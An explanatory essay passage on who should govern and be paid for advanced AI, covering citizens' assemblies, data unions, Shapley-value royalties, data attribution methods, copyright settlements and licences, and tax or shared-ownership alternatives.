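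Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The two imaginary companies are in the same position, since both would rather wait but each builds because it expects the other to. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs assurance more than force, meaning reliable evidence about what each laboratory is doing from a witness every side believes. Inspectors who work for the laboratories and judge them by the laboratories' own thresholds can't be that witness for a rival government.

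Their proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. Organisers of such assemblies choose members by lot, as for a jury, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already suggested a global assembly as a counterweight to competition between states.

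A government that sees AI as an ordinary source of military power may prefer the faster approach, so the argument depends on the belief that advanced AI could ruin even the country that builds it first. The argument comes partly from Tang, whose work in Taiwan was Lanier and Weyl's main example of an alternative to AI.

An assembly would also have to persuade governments that did not choose its members. If organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to the world's population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. The United States has received most of the world's AI computing capacity, and its government could ignore a decision it disliked.

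Consulting far more people might give the result more weight. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* discusses Landemore's suggestion that companies use their chatbots to ask the public about AI, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. But the companies would then be running a consultation about their own regulation, and small changes in a chatbot's wording of a question could change the answer.

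An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the random selection and organised debate of citizens' assemblies, and should study the lasting publics through which citizens influence government. Parties, unions and campaign groups can punish a government that ignores them, because they remain active after an assembly has disbanded, usually within a few months.

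## Could people be paid for what they contribute?

Lanier and Weyl's own remedy for concentrated power is data dignity, in which contributors would bargain together for credit and pay. This makes it closer to a trade union than to a citizens' assembly. Lanier emphasizes credit over money in his 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.* He wants digital material to be "connected with the humans who want to be known for having made it", and mentions payment only as part of "some versions of the idea".

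### Data as labour

The economic proposal is older. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, 2018) describes how companies treat data about their users as capital, which the companies create by watching people who don't object. It proposes treating the data at least partly as the users' work.

In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, the five blame the lack of payment partly on monopsony, a market with few buyers. Suppose a company pays 100 people $1 each for their data, and would have to offer everyone $1.10 to attract ten more. Its total bill would rise from $100 to $121, so each newcomer would add $2.10. The company will recruit them only if their data is worth that much, so it buys less data and pays less for it than it would if many companies were competing.

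The five suggest more competition, laws that give users ownership of their data and perhaps a minimum "data wage", and data labour unions that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, the same year), Lanier and Weyl called such bodies "mediators of individual data", or MIDs. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* describes a MID as larger than an individual but smaller than a nation. It would handle requests and payments for its members. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a hypothetical law requiring that members control these bodies by voting. Members who disliked a decision could move to another body, though they might lose access to some digital services.

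Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, argues that labour law exists mainly because workers bargain from a weak position, and that users bargain with platforms from a similar one. He accepts that tagging a photograph lacks the effort and personal importance people associate with a job.

Companies can also reply that they already pay people in free services. Lanier answered in 2014 that a civilisation needs formal economic benefits, and that a slum differs from a city because its people live on informal ones. People can't pay rent with free services, but a free email account might still be a fair exchange for a record of someone's clicks. According to Xische, Lanier would let people keep that bargain once they could see what the company had collected.

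The case for a union is that one person's data is nearly always replaceable. Suppose Anna and Ben have each written a guide to the same edible mushrooms, and Clara has written recipes. A user pays 12 cents for a wild mushroom recipe from a model that learned from all three. The answer would still be worth 12 cents if the model had Clara's recipes and only one of the guides, but it would be worth 3 cents with the recipes alone. If only Anna withdraws her guide, the company loses nothing, because it still has Ben's, so she has nothing to bargain with. The same is true of Ben. If they both withdraw, the company loses 9 cents, so together they can bargain over that amount.

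### Dividing twelve cents

A union still needs a rule for dividing the money. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published one in 1953. Imagine that contributors join one at a time, and credit each of them with the value their arrival adds. Since this depends on who came earlier, take the average over every possible order. In symbols, contributor *i* out of *n* receives

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

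The sum covers every group S that leaves out *i*, s is the number of people in the group, and v is the value a group produces. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. For the mushroom recipe, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Anna adds | Ben adds | Clara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Clara | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Anna, Clara, Ben | 6 | 0 | 6 |
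| Ben, Anna, Clara | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben, Clara, Anna | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Clara, Anna, Ben | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Clara, Ben, Anna | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **5** |

Shapley's rule is the only one with all of these properties: the payments add up to the total, people who add the same amount get the same amount, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the payment for two answers is the sum of the payments for each.

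It doesn't account for who wrote something first, which is a serious fault on a web full of copied pages. If Ben had copied Anna's guide, he would still get 3.5 cents. Without him, Anna would get 7.5 cents and Clara 4.5, so his copy would reduce Anna's pay by more than half.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, applied the rule to royalties. They measured a group's value by the probability that a model trained on its work would produce the same output. In one experiment they trained image models on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style a picture resembled got the largest share. When a picture resembled none of them, the four shares were nearly equal, which Wang and colleagues consider reasonable. But their formula always divides the full royalty, so each painter would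 get about a quarter of the money for a picture to which their work contributed almost nothing.

The larger problem is the amount of computation. Four painters form 16 possible groups, each of which needs its own model, and twenty painters form more than a million. Researchers can sample some of the groups instead, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. They warn that very small sources would get tiny and unreliable shares, which would affect most of the people Lanier and Weyl want to recognise.

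### Tracing an answer without retraining

Influence functions estimate what removing a document would do to a model, without actually training another one. The score of a training document *d* for an answer *q* is

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's error on a piece of text. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly that error changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply error across all the training data rises as those numbers move away from their trained values. A high score means training on the document made the model more likely to give that answer.

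Suppose a model consists of one number, the average of 100 rents, which is 10 (in hundreds of dollars). One of those rents is 14, and we want to know how it affects the model's error on a flat that costs 12. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradients are 10 − 14 = −4 and 10 − 12 = −2, H is 1, and the score is 8. Dividing the score by the 100 rents gives the predicted effect of removing the 14, which is to raise the error on the flat by 0.08. Removing it in fact lowers the average to 9.96 and raises the error by 0.082, very close to the estimate. A language model has billions of such numbers, and H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers use various approximations, which don't always give the same results.

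Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods by training a model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a well-known method, found the right document about 90 percent of the time when only one taught each fact, but fewer than a tenth of the documents when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 percent to 45 percent.

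Part of the problem was that the usual gradient for each word contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model is 99 percent sure of a word, the factor is 0.01, so the words it has learned best count least. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, but the invented facts had distinctive names that an ordinary keyword search also found easily.

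A company could exploit the faint traces to pay authors less. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, showed that a developer can use ordinary further training to cut authors' share of each dollar from 72 cents to 26 under the attribution method TRAK, and to 60 under another method. The developer doesn't need to break any rule or know which method the auditor uses, and an AI judge still found that the output resembled the authors' books. However, the experiment used a very small model and twenty books, and the most extreme version made the model much worse at predicting the authors' text. A commercial developer might not accept that loss to save on royalties.

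Even honest parties could disagree about which attribution method to use. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques sometimes did as well. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

The computing power these methods need is becoming less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a model with 110 billion parameters using four data centre chips. But they checked the methods' accuracy against actual retraining only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 512 passages of 128 tokens each. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is more than 200 million times as large as that test set.

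Contracts can allow for this uncertainty. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of AI-generated music, calculates that a platform should pay royalties when it can trace a musician's contribution precisely and a fixed fee when it can't. It finds that current methods for audio are too noisy to reward even musicians with distinctive styles. So for now, a fixed fee per work is more practical than a royalty on every answer.

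### How much money is there?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year. If it had paid a tenth of that to contributors, they would have shared $3 billion a year. The first two group sizes below are guesses.

| People sharing the money | Each person's share of a tenth of revenue | Each person's share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million professional writers and artists | $3,000 | $30,000 |
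| 100 million people who have posted something substantial | $30 | $300 |
| 6 billion internet users | $0.50 | $5 |

Another way is to pay by the word. If a training set contains 11.25 trillion words and $3 billion a year is split equally among them, an 80,000-word book earns about $21 a year.

The authors who sued Anthropic did far better. AP (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, agreed in 2025, which covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. A book would take more than 140 years to earn that much at $21 a year. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for $187.5 million and got just over $101 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

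Anthropic paid this money over pirated copies, not for training. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the company had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. A company that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would owe the authors nothing more under that ruling. Dozens of similar cases are under way, and other courts may decide differently.

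Licences are a better guide to what companies will pay for permission. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence for $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. The same year, News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year. Reddit kept the money, which came to less than a dollar a year for each of its daily users. The photograph agency Shutterstock does share its licensing revenue with photographers, as *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes.

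### Small sums and large owners

Supporters of payment can reply that the sums will grow. If AI companies one day took in a tenth of American output, about $3 trillion a year, and passed on two thirds of it, an American family of four would receive about $23,500 a year. Two thirds is roughly the share of national income that workers get. If the companies passed on a tenth, the family would get about $3,500. The amount depends mostly on bargaining power, so the unions matter more to the proposal than the tracing does.

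Organised owners already have that power. The Anthropic settlement covered only books with a timely copyright registration, which excludes nearly everything people write online. Many academics would also gain little, because publishers control the rights to their papers. A collective licence, in which one body collects fees for a whole class of creators, could include more people. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the Commission to make such voluntary licences easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. *At the boundary* summarises the work of the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who thinks that these schemes could be prohibitively expensive to arrange. Matthew Sag, another legal scholar, argues that they can't work at the scale of the internet.

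Requiring payment might also protect the largest AI companies from competition. The settlement cost Anthropic about 18 days of revenue at the spring rate, but a bill that size would bankrupt most start-ups. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that if developers of scientific models had to license everything, only a few rich institutions could afford to build them. This is a good argument against fixed fees, but a weaker one against charging a percentage of revenue. At 5 percent, a start-up with sales of $10 million would owe $500,000.

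Paying creators for training data could also reduce their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website that sells photographers' pictures alongside AI images based on them. If the site doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the pictures cheap enough to sell, or the less successful photographer will leave and take her data with her. If it shares its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so the site raises the price of her pictures and steers customers to the AI images. She earns more but loses her customers, which a photographer who wanted recognition might not regard as dignity. The result is theoretical and assumes that photographers can withdraw their data, which people whose posts are already in a training set can't do.

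The most serious objection is that companies may come to need less human data. If a laboratory could supply everything in the mushroom guides, Anna and Ben would add nothing in any order, and the Shapley rule would pay them nothing. Something like this already happens in mathematics and programming, where models train on answers checked by computer. A law could grant Anna and Ben royalties for what earlier models had learned from their guides, but they could no longer get anything by threatening to withdraw the guides. If pay depends on companies needing people's data, it would disappear just when people had lost their other income.

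### Taxes and shares

A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an equal payment, without tracing who contributed what. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. The payments would continue even if AI no longer needed human data. If the tax were on profits, a start-up without any would owe nothing, but so would a large company that spent all its revenue on chips. A levy on sales would avoid that problem. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun have proposed a levy on AI providers, but the money would go to copyright owners, so their plan would still need a rule for dividing it.

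A tax also usually benefits people in the country that collects it. An American dividend would give nothing to the labellers in Nairobi or to a Brazilian whose posts helped train the model. It wouldn't credit anyone either, or encourage people to contribute better data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tracing, by contrast, could reward people for writing what users want to know.

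Shared ownership is another possibility. Jonker mentions a proposal to treat data as capital, with users as investors who receive a financial stake. A simpler version would give a public fund shares in the companies. If the fund owned a tenth of companies worth $5 trillion in total, it would hold about $1,470 for each American, and a 4 percent return would pay each of them $59 a year. This is also a small sum, but the shares would become more valuable if AGI made the companies richer, whereas the price of human data would probably fall.

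People can support any of these schemes without rejecting the idea of AGI. Boaz Barak, a co-author of Wang and colleagues' royalty proposal, also works at OpenAI. In 2021 Altman, who expected AI to do most work, proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. Lanier and Weyl presented data as labour partly as a response to automation. Two years before they called the replacement of people a mirage, they and their co-authors hoped in the Brookings commentary that data as labour could provide income and meaning "in a world where many traditional occupations no longer exist".

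Someone who expects AGI would simply have reason to prefer shares to wages for data, and to secure them while companies still need people.
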